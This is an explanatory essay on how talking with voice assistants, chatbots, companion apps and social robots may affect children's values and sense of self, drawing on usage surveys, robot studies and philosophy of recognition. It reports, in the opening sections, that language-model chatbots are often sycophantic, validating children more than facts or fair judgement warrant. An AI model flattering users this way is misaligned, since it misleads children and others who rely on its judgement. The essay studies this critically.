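# How talking regularly with AI may shape children's autonomy, values and sense of self

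## The question, the systems and the argument

Conversational AI is any system that a person can hold a conversation with, in speech or writing. Children encounter it in voice assistants, AI toys, social robots and chatbots, including companion apps, which are chatbots that a company presents as a friend or character and designs for ongoing personal conversation. Most of these systems usually do what a child asks, and many readily agree with what a child says. Many developmental psychologists and philosophers hold that children develop minds of their own partly through dealing with people who don't so readily do what they ask or agree with what they say.

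If a four-year-old changes the rules halfway through a game, another four-year-old will probably protest, and may walk off. To keep the game going, the first child has to offer a reason or a trade, and finds out that the other player wanted something too. A talking toy may just accept the new rule and cheer. If a fifteen-year-old complains that a friend has betrayed her, her sister might ask what she said to the friend beforehand, while a chatbot may only tell her that her feelings are valid. A child might not learn from a partner that almost never objects that other people's wishes count, or how to keep a view, and when to drop it, once somebody has challenged it.

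In *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine*, an opinion piece for the World Economic Forum, Grindal argues that young children who rely on companions "who never say no, never misunderstand and never leave" may miss the practice friendship gives them in coping with frustration and repairing relationships. Today's systems often misunderstand small children, and most preschoolers can still tell a machine from a person by its late replies and mechanical voice. Grindal expects engineers to fix these problems, so the piece is largely a forecast. Grindal worries more about the gradual drift of a long relationship than about any single bad reply. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions from Britain's communications regulator, likewise looks beyond individual harmful messages.

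### What children talk to

Older voice assistants, such as Siri and Alexa in the 2010s, worked largely from a script. Software turned the child's speech into text, matched the text to a request the developers had planned for (play a song, set a timer, look up a fact), picked out the details and ran the corresponding routine. The reply came from a template or a database. When no routine fit, the device played a stock apology. A child couldn't have an argument with one of these assistants because its developers hadn't written replies for one.

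A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini runs on a language model, a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece based on the conversation so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of writing, then adjust it using feedback on its answers, including which answers people prefer. Nobody writes the replies in advance, so the chatbot can discuss a quarrel between friends or a sum in fractions, and it can agree, disagree, flatter or refuse. Which of these it tends to do depends on its training and on the instructions the company places before the conversation.

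Companion apps, of which Character.AI is the best known, use the same technology but give the chatbot a persona. The app adds a description of the character to the text that the model continues, often with notes from earlier chats that let the "friend" appear to remember last week. Social media companies have also put chatbots, such as Snapchat's My AI, in their own apps. Toys and social robots give the chatbot a face and a body.

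Scripted assistants and language models fail to object in different ways. A scripted assistant either complies, doing what the user asks without objection, or breaks down. A language model can also be sycophantic, agreeing with or validating a user more than the facts or a fair judgement warrant, and researchers have measured this tendency in many models. A six-year-old who barks orders at a speaker meets compliance, while a fourteen-year-old who explains to a chatbot why everyone at school is against her may meet sycophancy. Sycophancy seems to merit more concern where values are at stake, because it validates the child's judgement rather than just carrying out a command. Companies now build language models into speakers and toys too, so parents can no longer tell from the casing which kind of system is inside, and the results of an experiment with the Alexa of 2018 may have little bearing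 on a device with the same name today.

### Who uses it, and for what

Figures on children's use of AI quickly go out of date. Bickham, Schwamm and Izenman reported in 2024 that 87% of American children aged three to twelve had access to AI-powered devices and that half used them daily. These devices ranged from voice assistants to smartphones, so the 87% figure measures access to devices, not how many children had conversations with AI.

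Surveys from 2026 come closer. The survey behind Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) covered 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article by the Irish online-safety group Children of the Digital Age. The same group's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) gives Irish figures from the charity CyberSafeKids. In the United States, the advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 about their free time, and Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) breaks the results down by age. In France, the polling firm YouGov questioned 970 children aged 11 to 17 in June, and Galissaire's *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About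 the EU Kids Act* (2026) describes the survey.

| Country and source | Age | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Ofcom | 8–17 | 81% | used a chatbot in the past six months, among children online |
| Ireland, Children of the Digital Age | 8–12 | 55% | use chatbots |
| | 12–15 | 76% | use chatbots |
| US, Youth AI Safety Institute | 9 | 36% | have used a chatbot or companion |
| | 11 | 55% | have used a chatbot or companion |
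| | 13 | 73% | have used a chatbot or companion |
| France, Galissaire | 11–12 | 40% | use general-purpose AI at least weekly |

Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives a narrower age range for the British figure of 81%, from 11 to 17. If the wider range is right, British eight- and nine-year-olds probably use chatbots much more than American ones do. This is possible because the American survey was about free time, while Ofcom's figure includes homework, but the narrower range would be more consistent with the figures from other countries.

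Most of this use is practical. *Children of the Digital Age* reports that 53% of British child users turned to chatbots for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, found a similar pattern in autumn 2025. Of these teenagers, 57% had used chatbots to look for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun, while 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

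Other surveys suggest that personal use is far more common. The Jed Foundation, an American mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17. Nearly two-thirds used AI for schoolwork and also used it either as a companion or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Differences in the questions asked probably explain part of the gap. One 17-year-old told NPR that when she has too many tasks, she uses a chatbot to put them in order. She might well tick "overwhelmed", but it would be odd to call that companionship. A 15-year-old had kept asking ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether he would be OK, which is closer to companionship. Narrow questions can also miss relevant conversations. *Children of the Digital Age* gives the hypothetical example of a pupil who finishes a maths exercise and then asks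 the same chatbot why a friend has stopped speaking to them. That pupil may never think of the exchange as "company", though it is the sort of conversation at issue.

A minority of children, including some quite young ones, confide in AI, though the size of that minority depends on how the question is worded. In the French survey, 16% of 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used companion apps, and 14% of the AI users in that age group said they confided in AI. Yet few young users are very fond of the technology. About a quarter of American 9- to 12-year-olds and nearly half of teenagers use AI at least weekly, but only 15% of the younger users and 11% of the teenage users enjoy it "a lot". This is the widest gap between use and enjoyment that Common Sense Media found for any screen medium.

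None of these surveys covers children under eight. For preschoolers, researchers have to rely mostly on parents, who may not know how often their children use AI. French parents put weekly use among 11- and 12-year-olds at 26%, while the children reported 40%.

### The argument

The worry about partners that never object can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Children treat conversational AI as a social partner of some kind.
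2. To form a self and values of their own, children need partners who push back.
3. The AI that children use seldom pushes back.
4. What happens with AI carries over to children's dealings with people, or displaces them.

So regular conversation with AI could distort how children's values and sense of self form.

Pushing back means disagreeing, refusing or making a claim of one's own, and holding to it unless the other side gives a reason to yield. A chatbot that declines a request but gives way when the child rephrases it has not pushed back in this sense. Values are what a person considers good, right or worth caring about and uses to guide choices. The self here covers both self-concept, meaning people's beliefs about who they are, and autonomy, meaning the ability to judge and act for reasons one can examine and accept as one's own. Carryover is the spread of a habit from machines to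 people, such as when a child who orders a smart speaker around starts ordering a brother around. Displacement is time or trust given to AI that would otherwise have gone to people.

Carryover seems to depend on children seeing the AI as a social partner, since nobody expects a child who is rough with a vending machine to become rough with people. Displacement can happen without this, just as television can take up an afternoon without anyone mistaking it for a friend. Showing that children know they are talking to a machine therefore answers only part of the argument.

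The premise about push-back is easy to overstate, because children can need some partners who object without needing every partner to. Dolls, diaries and dogs don't argue with children, and few people blame them for how a child turns out. A child with two siblings and a strict teacher could spend an hour a day with a flattering chatbot and still meet plenty of opposition. A defender of the argument can reply that a doll doesn't answer, whereas a chatbot responds with what sounds like a verdict on what the child has just said. That reply is fair, but the argument still depends heavily on displacement, or how much of a child's social life the AI takes up, and on carryover, or how much it affects the rest.

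The premises also call for different evidence. To find out whether children treat AI as a social partner, researchers have to watch what children do with it and ask what they believe about it, because behaviour and beliefs can differ. A child who asks a smart speaker how old it is may think of it as a person, or may just want to hear what it says. Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI Report* (2025), from a British online-safety organisation, found that 35% of children who had used chatbots said it felt like talking to a friend, rising to 50% among vulnerable children. These figures don't show whether the children think they owe the "friend" anything.

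Whether a self needs opposition is partly a philosophical question about what it means to hold a value as one's own, and partly a question for developmental psychology, which can compare children who argue things through with children who don't. Both can be studied without AI. Testers can measure how often AI objects without involving children, by giving a model false claims or one-sided stories and counting how often it accepts them, though these counts go out of date when a new model is released. Carryover and displacement are the hardest to establish because researchers have to observe the same children both with AI and with other children, preferably for years, and chatbots of the present kind have been in wide use only since the end of 2022.

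### How researchers study it

In a survey, researchers ask children or parents what they do and think. The answers can show how common a habit is, though they depend on memory, candour and how the questions are worded. They cannot establish how the habit affects people.

In a correlational study, researchers check whether two things go together across many children. The Jed Foundation found that pupils who used AI when in emotional distress also reported poorer mental health and more suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, told NPR that AI use may make pupils feel worse, or pupils who already feel bad may seek out AI, and that the data don't show which. The psychologist Anne Maheux, who had no part in the survey, said that preliminary data from other researchers suggest both happen. In the French survey, half of regular companion users reported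 negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers surveyed, but the direction of the link is again unclear.

Researchers run experiments to separate cause from effect. They might randomly assign children to play with a robot that objects or with one that complies, and then watch how each child treats another child. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce is evidence that the robot's behaviour caused it. But these experiments are artificial, and many last a single session in a laboratory, while the argument is about years of talk at home.

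Many experiments with robots are also Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person controls a machine that the participants believe acts by itself. Peter Kahn's team used the method for Robovie, a humanoid robot that protested when an adult put it in a closet. The hidden operator lets researchers follow a script exactly, without software errors, and test behaviour that no product yet offers. The results therefore show how children respond to such a machine, which may differ from the ones they have at home.

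### Why age matters

Surveys divide childhood at different ages, but the argument needs at least three groups. Preschoolers, roughly three to five, are still learning to tell pretense from reality. Grindal notes that they often cannot tell whether they saw something, imagined it or heard it from someone, and that they readily believe objects have feelings. Most children under five also assume that others see and think as they do, and a few minutes of fighting over toys helps to correct that. A compliant AI partner might deprive them of practice at noticing that other people have minds of their own.

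Schoolchildren, from about six to twelve, are mostly past that stage. They are learning about rules, fairness and how to stay friends after a quarrel, and chatbot use rises fastest in this group. Adolescents use AI most. According to Grindal, they generally see it as a tool, and 80% say they put real friends ahead of AI companions. But the American Psychological Association warns that they question a chatbot's accuracy or intent less than adults do, and may mistake simulated empathy for understanding. They are also at the age when people ask who they are and revise the values they grew up with.

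Combining evidence from different ages can make the argument look stronger than it is. The most readily available evidence that children treat a machine as somebody comes from preschoolers, such as four-year-olds with robots, while testers have measured sycophancy in chatbots that mostly older children use. The argument needs both premises to be true of children of the same age and the systems they talk to.

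## Whether children think AI has a mind and moral claims

The first premise of the argument is that children treat conversational AI as some kind of social partner. A child who does so might believe any of three things: that the AI is alive, that it has a mind, or that it has moral standing, meaning that people can wrong it as they can wrong an animal but not a tool. People often confuse these beliefs.

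A child can believe that an AI is alive, that it has a mind, or that it can be wronged, without believing the other two. Most people think an oak is alive without thinking it has a mind, and a child can think that a smart speaker knows everything and still see nothing wrong with yelling at it. Psychologists who study how people attribute minds to things also distinguish agency, the capacity to think, plan and choose, from experience, the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear or happiness. *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2025) describes a 2007 study in which Gray and colleagues found that adults blame things with agency for what they do, and want to protect things with experience from harm. The adults thought robots had some agency but little experience, which would make a robot something they could blame but had little reason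 to protect. A child's remark that Alexa is clever is therefore weak evidence that she thinks she owes Alexa anything.

### A robot in a closet

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) asked children about all three beliefs right after the children had watched an adult mistreat a robot. They invited 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, to a laboratory at the University of Washington to meet Robovie, the humanoid robot with a hidden operator. Most of the children were fooled. When an interviewer mentioned another child's guess that somebody at a computer was controlling Robovie, 81% said that child was wrong.

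Each session lasted about 15 minutes and followed a script. Robovie greeted the child by name, shook hands and talked about the coral in an aquarium. It disagreed with the experimenter on a point of fact and turned out to be right. It asked the child to move a ball out of its way. It complimented the child's shoes but got their colour wrong, calling them orange, and apologised. They played I Spy, and Robovie asked for a hug. During the next round, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it hadn't had enough chances to guess. The second experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie replied that it did matter and that the remark hurt its feelings. At the closet door it said it was scared of the dark, but the experimenter put it inside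 anyway.

Of the 90 children, 97% shook the robot's hand and 94% hugged it. More than half (58%) did not correct the mistake about the shoes. When the interviewer later asked why, 37% said they had wanted to be polite or had found the moment awkward.

In the 50-minute interview that followed, only 14% of the children called Robovie a living being, while 48% said it wasn't one and 38% wouldn't choose. One child described it as "half living, half not". But 79% said it was intelligent, and 60% said it had feelings. Most said it could be their friend (77%) and that they would trust it with a secret (57%). If Robovie told them it was sad, 81% said they would feel they needed to comfort it.

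Just over half of the children (54%) said that it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet. Almost all (98%) said the same about a person in a similar situation, and none said it about a broom. A child might disapprove only because the adult spoiled a game, so Kahn and colleagues added a stricter test from research on moral development. To pass, a child had to say that the act was wrong because it was unfair or harmful to Robovie, and that it would still be wrong in a country where everybody did it. Only 31% passed. But only 74% passed when the victim was a person, so many children who surely believe that people have moral standing also fail the test.

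All 90 children heard Robovie plead, and no comparison group saw it led away without protest, so nobody can tell how much of the children's concern came from what they thought Robovie was and how much from the claims it made. The researchers recorded spoken reactions from only a handful of children while the experimenter led the robot away. This may not mean the others were unconcerned, because a nine-year-old might not contradict an unfamiliar adult on behalf of a person either.

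The answers varied with age, as these figures from Kahn and colleagues show.

| What the child said about Robovie | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| It can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| It was not all right to put it in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| It was not all right to stop its turn in the game | 70% | 93% | 57% |
| People should pay it if it teaches all day | 50% | 50% | 24% |
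| A person cannot own it | 13% | 20% | 10% |

With 30 children in a group, each child accounts for about three percentage points, and the researchers found no significant difference between the 9- and 12-year-olds on their overall scales. The 15-year-olds scored significantly lower than the younger children on mind, friendship and moral standing. Kahn and colleagues write that more than half of the 15-year-olds still saw Robovie as a mental, social and partly moral being. That seems generous given their own figures. Fewer than half of the 15-year-olds said that Robovie had feelings, and when the researchers grouped children by their overall pattern of answers, only 12 of the 30 were in groups that scored high on both mind and friendship.

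### A friend that people can own

Most of the children (77%) said that Robovie could be their friend, but only 14% said that a person couldn't own it, and just 11% said that a person couldn't sell it. So at least 63% accepted it as a possible friend without ruling out that a person could own it.

It would be wrong to sell a human friend, but people buy and sell dogs while calling them friends and thinking it wrong to hurt them. Some of the children's other answers suggest that they see Robovie in roughly the same way. The interviewer asked them to imagine aliens arriving on an Earth with no people left, only robots like Robovie. 63% said it would be wrong for the aliens to sell Robovie, and 79% said it would be wrong to crush it for scrap. The researchers designed the story to remove human interests. Only 11% had objected to selling Robovie outside this story, and the increase to 63% suggests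 that many children think a robot has some moral claims but rank people's claims higher. However, the children may have objected simply because the aliens would be taking something that wasn't theirs.

The children also described a friendship that required very little of them. One child told Kahn and colleagues that turning to Robovie when lonely wouldn't be like going kayaking together, but more like "sitting there, just talking to him about like your day". Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, interviewed Scottish primary pupils about smart speakers. One girl explained why Alexa was a friend: "She doesn't go, 'No, I don't want to', she just plays it." The same girl thought that if Alexa were alive, it would be mean back to anyone who was mean to it. So she knew a living friend would push back, and she liked that Alexa didn't. Kahn and colleagues worry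 about this kind of friendship, and ask whether a robot that obeys every order would make the child a master and the robot a servant.

### Robot dogs, vacuum cleaners and smart speakers

Robovie was a laboratory machine, but researchers had earlier studied children with a commercial robot, AIBO, a robot dog that Sony sold for about $1,500. *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot* (Shen, 2015) summarises a study in which 80 preschoolers played with AIBO and with a stuffed dog. The children tried 683 times to get AIBO to respond, for instance by offering it something or giving it an order, but only 180 times with the stuffed dog. They threw or roughly handled the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO 39 times.

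In a later study described by Kahn and colleagues, 76% of children granted AIBO moral standing, not far below the 86% who granted it to a live dog. But two of the five questions were about whether it was OK to throw AIBO in the garbage or destroy it, and a child could object to doing that to any expensive computer. In more than 3,000 postings on AIBO forums, where no interviewer was asking questions, people (presumably adults) often said the robot dog had mental states (60%) but rarely said it had moral standing (12%).

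Smart speakers raise the same measurement problem. In Andries and Robertson's questionnaire of 166 children aged 8 to 11, 55% said it was not acceptable to throw away a broken speaker. In interviews, children more often pointed out that throwing devices away is bad for the environment than expressed loyalty to the speaker, though one child did propose a gravestone in the garden.

Flanagan and colleagues (2023), in *The minds of machines*, asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about Alexa, the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and a small humanoid robot. According to Duke University, where Flanagan was a visiting scholar, the children said that Alexa could think, choose to speak and feel emotions, but that a Roomba had neither feelings nor mental abilities. Yet they thought that neither device deserved to be yelled at or harmed. Neuroscience News reports that this view was weaker among older children.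 Since the children objected to harming a Roomba even though they thought it had no feelings, such objections are poor evidence that children believe a machine has a mind. They may have learned not to shout or break things.

Shen avoided this problem by counting only moral reasons that children gave on behalf of the machine itself. The study used a toy robot called Momo, with a smartphone for a face and no hidden operator, and Shen made sure every child saw it fail to understand at least twice. Then a visitor lost patience with it and hit it on the head with a book. Of the 120 children, aged 8 to 9 or 14 to 15, half met the whole robot and half met only the face on the phone. By the same strict criteria that Kahn's team used, most of the children who met the robot judged the blow morally wrong. Those who met only the face were less likely to do so, and in both cases older children were less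 likely to than younger ones. Some children reasoned that Momo had feelings because somebody had programmed them in. Because having a body made a difference, results from robots may not apply to chatbots, which usually have no body.

Most of the Scottish pupils (82%) classed Alexa as "artificial intelligence", while 15% called it an object and only 1% called it human. They were less sure whether their speaker had feelings, with 28% saying yes, 35% no and 37% maybe. Most (79%) thought Alexa was smart, but only 13% thought that speakers choose to do things. This seems to conflict with the American children's view that Alexa can choose to speak, though "choosing to do things" may be a harder test. Earlier studies that Andries and Robertson review had similar findings. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues (2021) found that children credit assistants with intelligence and a capacity for friendship,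 and that older children are less inclined to grant them social and emotional qualities. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) found that children know these devices aren't alive and can't breathe. Children's views apparently also depend on how lifelike and clever the device seems, a point for which Andries and Robertson cite Xu and Warschauer (2020).

Some children also distinguish morally between assistants and people. Festerling and Siraj (2020) watched 27 German children aged 6 to 10 talk to voice assistants. Some said please and thank you, but more were unfriendly or even aggressive. The children thought that always being ready to answer was characteristic of machines, and that people, unlike assistants, have a right to stay silent or ignore someone.

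*Exploring children's exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations* (2022) is a correlational survey of 143 children aged 7 to 11 and their parents. It found hints that children with more exposure to voice assistants describe technology in more psychological terms, but no clear sign that they confuse it with living things.

### What changes as children grow up

Unlike Kahn's team, Reinecke and colleagues compared children with adults. They told 116 children aged 4 to 13, and later 156 American adults, short illustrated stories in which a boy pushes a character called Drew to the ground or calls him a mean name. Drew was a boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear, depending on the listener. The listeners then rated Drew's mental abilities and how much the act had hurt him, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot).

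| Average rating | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, by children | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Agency, by adults | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Experience, by children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Experience, by adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Hurt by the act, children's view | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Hurt by the act, adults' view | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Children and adults roughly agree that a robot can plan and remember, but they disagree about whether it can feel, a capacity on which adults rate the robot the same as the bear. An experiment with 148 children aged 5 to 10 suggests that this change happens gradually over these years. The older the children were, the less they thought a robot could feel, and the more acceptable they found it to push or insult one. Beliefs about what a target could feel predicted these moral judgements better than beliefs about how well it could think.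 This may help to explain the Robovie results, since the 15-year-olds who doubted the robot's feelings were also the least troubled by its being put in the closet.

These studies do not show whether believing that a machine has a mind changes how a child responds to it, or whether children who like a machine then credit it with a mind. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) addressed this by telling 287 children aged 6 to 9, across three studies, what each robot's mind was like. The children saw pictures of robots that were identical except for colour. One was described as able to understand and remember, another as able to feel love and sadness, and another as able to feel hunger and pain, while a control robot could do none of these things. Two of the studies used ratings, and the more careful one checked that the children had understood the descriptions. In that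 study, children's wish to be friends with the robot averaged about 2 out of 3 for both the thinking robot and the loving one, 1.75 for the robot with bodily feelings and 1.27 for the control. Children judged the loving robot the nicest and the thinking robot the smartest. From about age seven and a half, they preferred the thinking robot's names for unfamiliar objects to the loving robot's.

Children find a robot more attractive when it is described as having a mind, and from about seven or eight they care which kind of mind it is. But on average they also wanted, a little, to be friends with the control robot, even though an experimenter had just told them it couldn't understand or feel anything. The word "friend" in a survey about chatbots can therefore mean less than an adult reader might suppose.

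### Chatbots

Most of this evidence comes from studies of robots and older, scripted smart speakers. Evidence on systems built on language models is newer and more limited. Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, had 23 children aged 5 and 6 make up stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on GPT-4. Each child told stories with Fluffo, with a parent and with both, then answered yes-or-no questions about what each partner could do. Out of five points per topic, Fluffo averaged 4.4 for knowing and learning, 4.0 for seeing and hearing, and 3.6 for emotions. Parents averaged between 4.6 and nearly 5 on every topic.

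The gap between knowing and feeling resembles what Reinecke's team found for robots, though the children here attributed a good deal of both to the AI. Kim and colleagues didn't ask about a stuffed toy or a simpler machine for comparison, so part of the scores may reflect a general tendency to say yes. They also measured blood flow in the front of the brain. Children who were surer that Fluffo could see and hear showed more activity, when alone with it, in a region that people use to work out what others are thinking. This result is tentative and needs further research because only 18 recordings were usable.

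*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies from 2022 to 2025. In 20 of them, children formed a social tie with the chatbot, treating it as a teacher, a teammate, a close friend or, in one study of adolescents, a romantic partner. When a chatbot fell silent, some children explained that it was tired, scared or dead. They did so even with characters that looked like a tree or an emu, and Jayathilake and Ma conclude that fluent conversation alone may be enough to make a machine seem human. If they are right, the lack of a body, which mattered in Shen's study, may matter less when a machine talks well.

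Eight of the 35 studies describe what the reviewers call "dual consciousness", in which a child correctly explains that people programmed the chatbot and then asks it whether it is happy. Children said please and thank you to chatbots, but in one study adolescents also deliberately insulted and manipulated them to see how they would react. Jayathilake and Ma treat such cruelty as specific to adolescence, but a single study is weak evidence for that. Most of the studies were short, often a single session, and few included children under six.

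### Whether children are only pretending

Even if all these figures are accurate, the children may have been playing. In a 2008 keynote address that Kahn and colleagues discuss, Clark argued that people are well practised in dealing with characters, or "dynamic depictions" of people. A theatre audience can fear for King Lear without believing the actor is a king. On this view, a robot creates a similar make-believe scene, and a child who comforts it is playing a part.

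Some evidence suggests that children may only be pretending when they say that objects have minds. In the first experiment by Reinecke and colleagues, children rated the toy bear's hurt at 2.04 out of 3, which is hard to take as a serious opinion. The team later tested whether children would give something up for such objects. They gave 151 children tokens that could be exchanged for a prize, and let them give some away to a boy, a robot, a toy bear and a rock. Children who were only pretending that the rock had a mind should have given it nothing, but some children gave it tokens. The children gave the robot about as many tokens as the boy, but they didn't give the bear significantly fewer than the boy either. They also made these choices in front of an experimenter, which may have made them generous. Reinecke and colleagues allow that the younger children may really have believed that the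 robot had a mind, but concede that the experiment didn't settle the question.

The personal questions that children ask devices are just as ambiguous, since they can come from a belief that the device has a mind or from curiosity. Lovato and colleagues (2019) recorded many such questions from five- and six-year-olds using Google Assistant, such as how old it was and what colour it liked. Oh and colleagues (2025) found that eight- to ten-year-olds also asked a newer kind of chatbot some personal questions, though most of their questions were factual.

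Curiosity about a gadget wears off, so long trials should help show whether novelty explains how children treat robots. The few that Shen reviews suggest that more than novelty is involved. Kanda and colleagues (2007) placed Robovie in a Japanese elementary school for two months, and many pupils formed something like a friendship with it that lasted throughout the trial. In another trial, toddlers at a daycare centre spent five months with a humanoid robot and increasingly treated it like another toddler, while they continued to handle a toy robot roughly. But children can also keep up pretend play for a long time, as they do with dolls, so a lasting bond with a robot may still be pretence.

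Kahn and colleagues offer three replies to Clark. The first two are that the children held to their views through an hour-long session in which the interviewer sometimes challenged them, and that the children's actions matched what they said. Neither point is decisive, because a child absorbed in a game will also defend it and act it out consistently. The third reply, which is stronger, draws on a 2010 dissertation by Severson, a member of the team. Severson showed 7- and 10-year-olds a robot dinosaur called Pleo, a dog, a stuffed animal, a tree and a computer. Whenever a child credited one of them with a feeling or a moral claim, Severson asked whether the child had to pretend this was true. Children said they were pretending about the stuffed animal but not about Pleo.

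At seven, then, children can tell when they are pretending, and they don't class a robot with stuffed toys. Some doubt remains because one of the questions was whether Pleo could feel a touch. If a robot moves when a child strokes it, the child may deny pretending and mean only that it notices her hand. Severson also didn't test preschoolers, for whom the worry about make-believe is greatest. Kahn and colleagues admit that their replies don't address a more persistent kind of pretence, like that of a minister who preaches for years without believing. The "suspension of disbelief" that Jayathilake and Ma find in children who use chatbots seems to lie between Clark's theatre and sincere belief, since the child knows what the chatbot is but still talks to it as somebody.

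### How much of the premise survives

Good evidence supports a modest version of the premise. Up to about the age of twelve, most children in these studies treat talking machines as they would a person, credit them with knowledge and thought, and are willing to call them friends. They can do this without being mistaken about what the machine is, and very few think it is alive. Even if some of it is play, the child is still practising a way of talking with a partner, and the argument about push-back is mainly about that practice.

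There is much less evidence for the stronger idea that children feel bound by an AI's moral claims as they would by another child's. Children's belief that machines have feelings is inconsistent and fades through the school years, as does their concern about mistreating machines. Adolescents, who use chatbots most, were the most sceptical group in both the Robovie and Momo studies. The best evidence that children think a machine can be wronged comes from experiments in which an adult hit a robot with a book or shut it away while it pleaded. A chatbot that responds cheerfully to whatever a child says gives her little reason to ask whether she has treated it badly. She may confide in it without feeling that she owes it anything.

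## Recognition and how a self depends on other people

The second premise is that children need partners who push back in order to form a self and values of their own. The philosophers behind it doubt that a friend who makes no claims on anybody can do for a person what other friends do. They think such a friendship lacks recognition, which means treating someone as a person whose needs, claims and abilities count, and receiving the same treatment in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition* traces the idea to Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who argued in 1796 that people become aware of their own freedom when somebody else "summons" them by speaking or acting. For example, a girl who hears another child ask for a turn on the swing has to understand that he chose to ask, and that she can say yes or no.

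### Hegel's lord and bondsman

Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel adapted Fichte's idea in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), where he describes a fight between two people who don't yet see each other as persons. Each feels certain of being free and independent, but that certainty is private and could be an illusion unless somebody else acknowledges their freedom, so each wants the other's acknowledgement. They fight to the death to prove that they care more about their freedom than about staying alive. But if one of them dies, the survivor has nobody left to acknowledge him, so the story can only continue if one gives in because he is afraid to die. The one who gives in becomes the bondsman, and the other becomes the lord.

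Hegel thinks that the lord has failed, even though the bondsman prepares whatever he wants to consume and acknowledges him as his superior. The lord wanted an independent person to confirm his independence, but by winning he has made the only available person dependent on him. In proper recognition, each person would make the same demands on himself as on the other. Because the lord gives all the orders and the bondsman only obeys, their recognition is "one-sided and unequal".

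The bondsman's acknowledgement is worth little because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he doesn't count as a competent judge. It also matters that he can't withhold it. Suppose a girl orders her little brother to say that he loves her drawing, and he says so. He may really love it, but she can't tell, because he would have said the same about a scribble.

These explanations have different consequences for children who talk with AI. A child who thinks of a smart speaker as a gadget is like a lord who looks down on his servant, and its praise will mean little to her. A teenager who thinks a chatbot is a fair judge may value its praise a great deal. Unlike Hegel's lord, who finds out what is wrong with his position, she may not realise that the chatbot would have praised almost anything she wrote.

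The bondsman does better in the long run. He has to put off his own desires and work on things that resist him, and he sees something of himself in the finished work. Hegel writes that the bondsman comes to have a "mind of his own" this way, even though he works to carry out someone else's wishes. The lord never deals with this resistance because he only consumes the results. So even for Hegel, resistance can come from things as well as from other people. A child can also learn what she is able to do by struggling with a bicycle that keeps falling over. But a pupil who has a chatbot write her essay is in much the same position as the lord, because she gets the result without working on it herself.

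Hegel was not describing how children grow up, so drawing a claim about children from his story requires a theory of how a self develops. The story also can't be applied to children too literally, partly because Hegel thought the bondsman needed to have feared for his life. Philosophers still disagree about what the story shows. *What's Wrong with the Master?*, a paper critical of the argument, lists several readings, including that domination defeats itself, that the search for complete independence defeats itself, and that the whole drama takes place inside a single mind.

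### Taking over other people's attitudes

The American philosopher George Herbert Mead had such a theory. His most famous work, *Mind Self and Society*, is a posthumous compilation of student notes and unpublished manuscripts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead*. In it, Mead divides the self into a "me", the organised set of other people's attitudes that a person has adopted, and an "I", the person's response to them. A baseball player holding the ball knows what his teammates want from him, and this knowledge is his "me" at that moment. His throw is the "I", and nobody, including him, knows beforehand whether it will be brilliant or a mistake.

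In *Mind Self and Society*, Mead explains that children build up a "me" gradually. In pretend play a child takes one role after another, for example by handing over money as the customer and then accepting it as the shopkeeper. At this stage what a child is at one moment doesn't settle what he will be at the next, so nobody can count on him. In a game with rules, such as baseball, a child has to keep the positions of all the other players in mind at once and let them guide what he does. Mead calls this combined point of view the "generalized other". He thinks that people get their principles in the same way, by taking over attitudes that a whole community shares. Ownership also depends on seeing one's claim as others see it, which is why a dog can fight for its bone without owning it.

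Mead supports only part of the premise about push-back. His theory requires other people with positions of their own, but they needn't be opponents, and the players in his example mostly cooperate. He does explain why a partner who accepts every change of the rules is a poor one. If a toy lets a four-year-old change the game whenever she is losing, she is still at the stage of pretend play and doesn't have to take anyone else's position into account. Mead also says that children especially take over the attitudes of people who control them and whom they depend on. A smart speaker that follows orders would then have little influence on a child's "me". A chatbot that a lonely teenager confides everything to might have much more, and if it always expresses admiration for her, that admiration could become part of how she sees herself.

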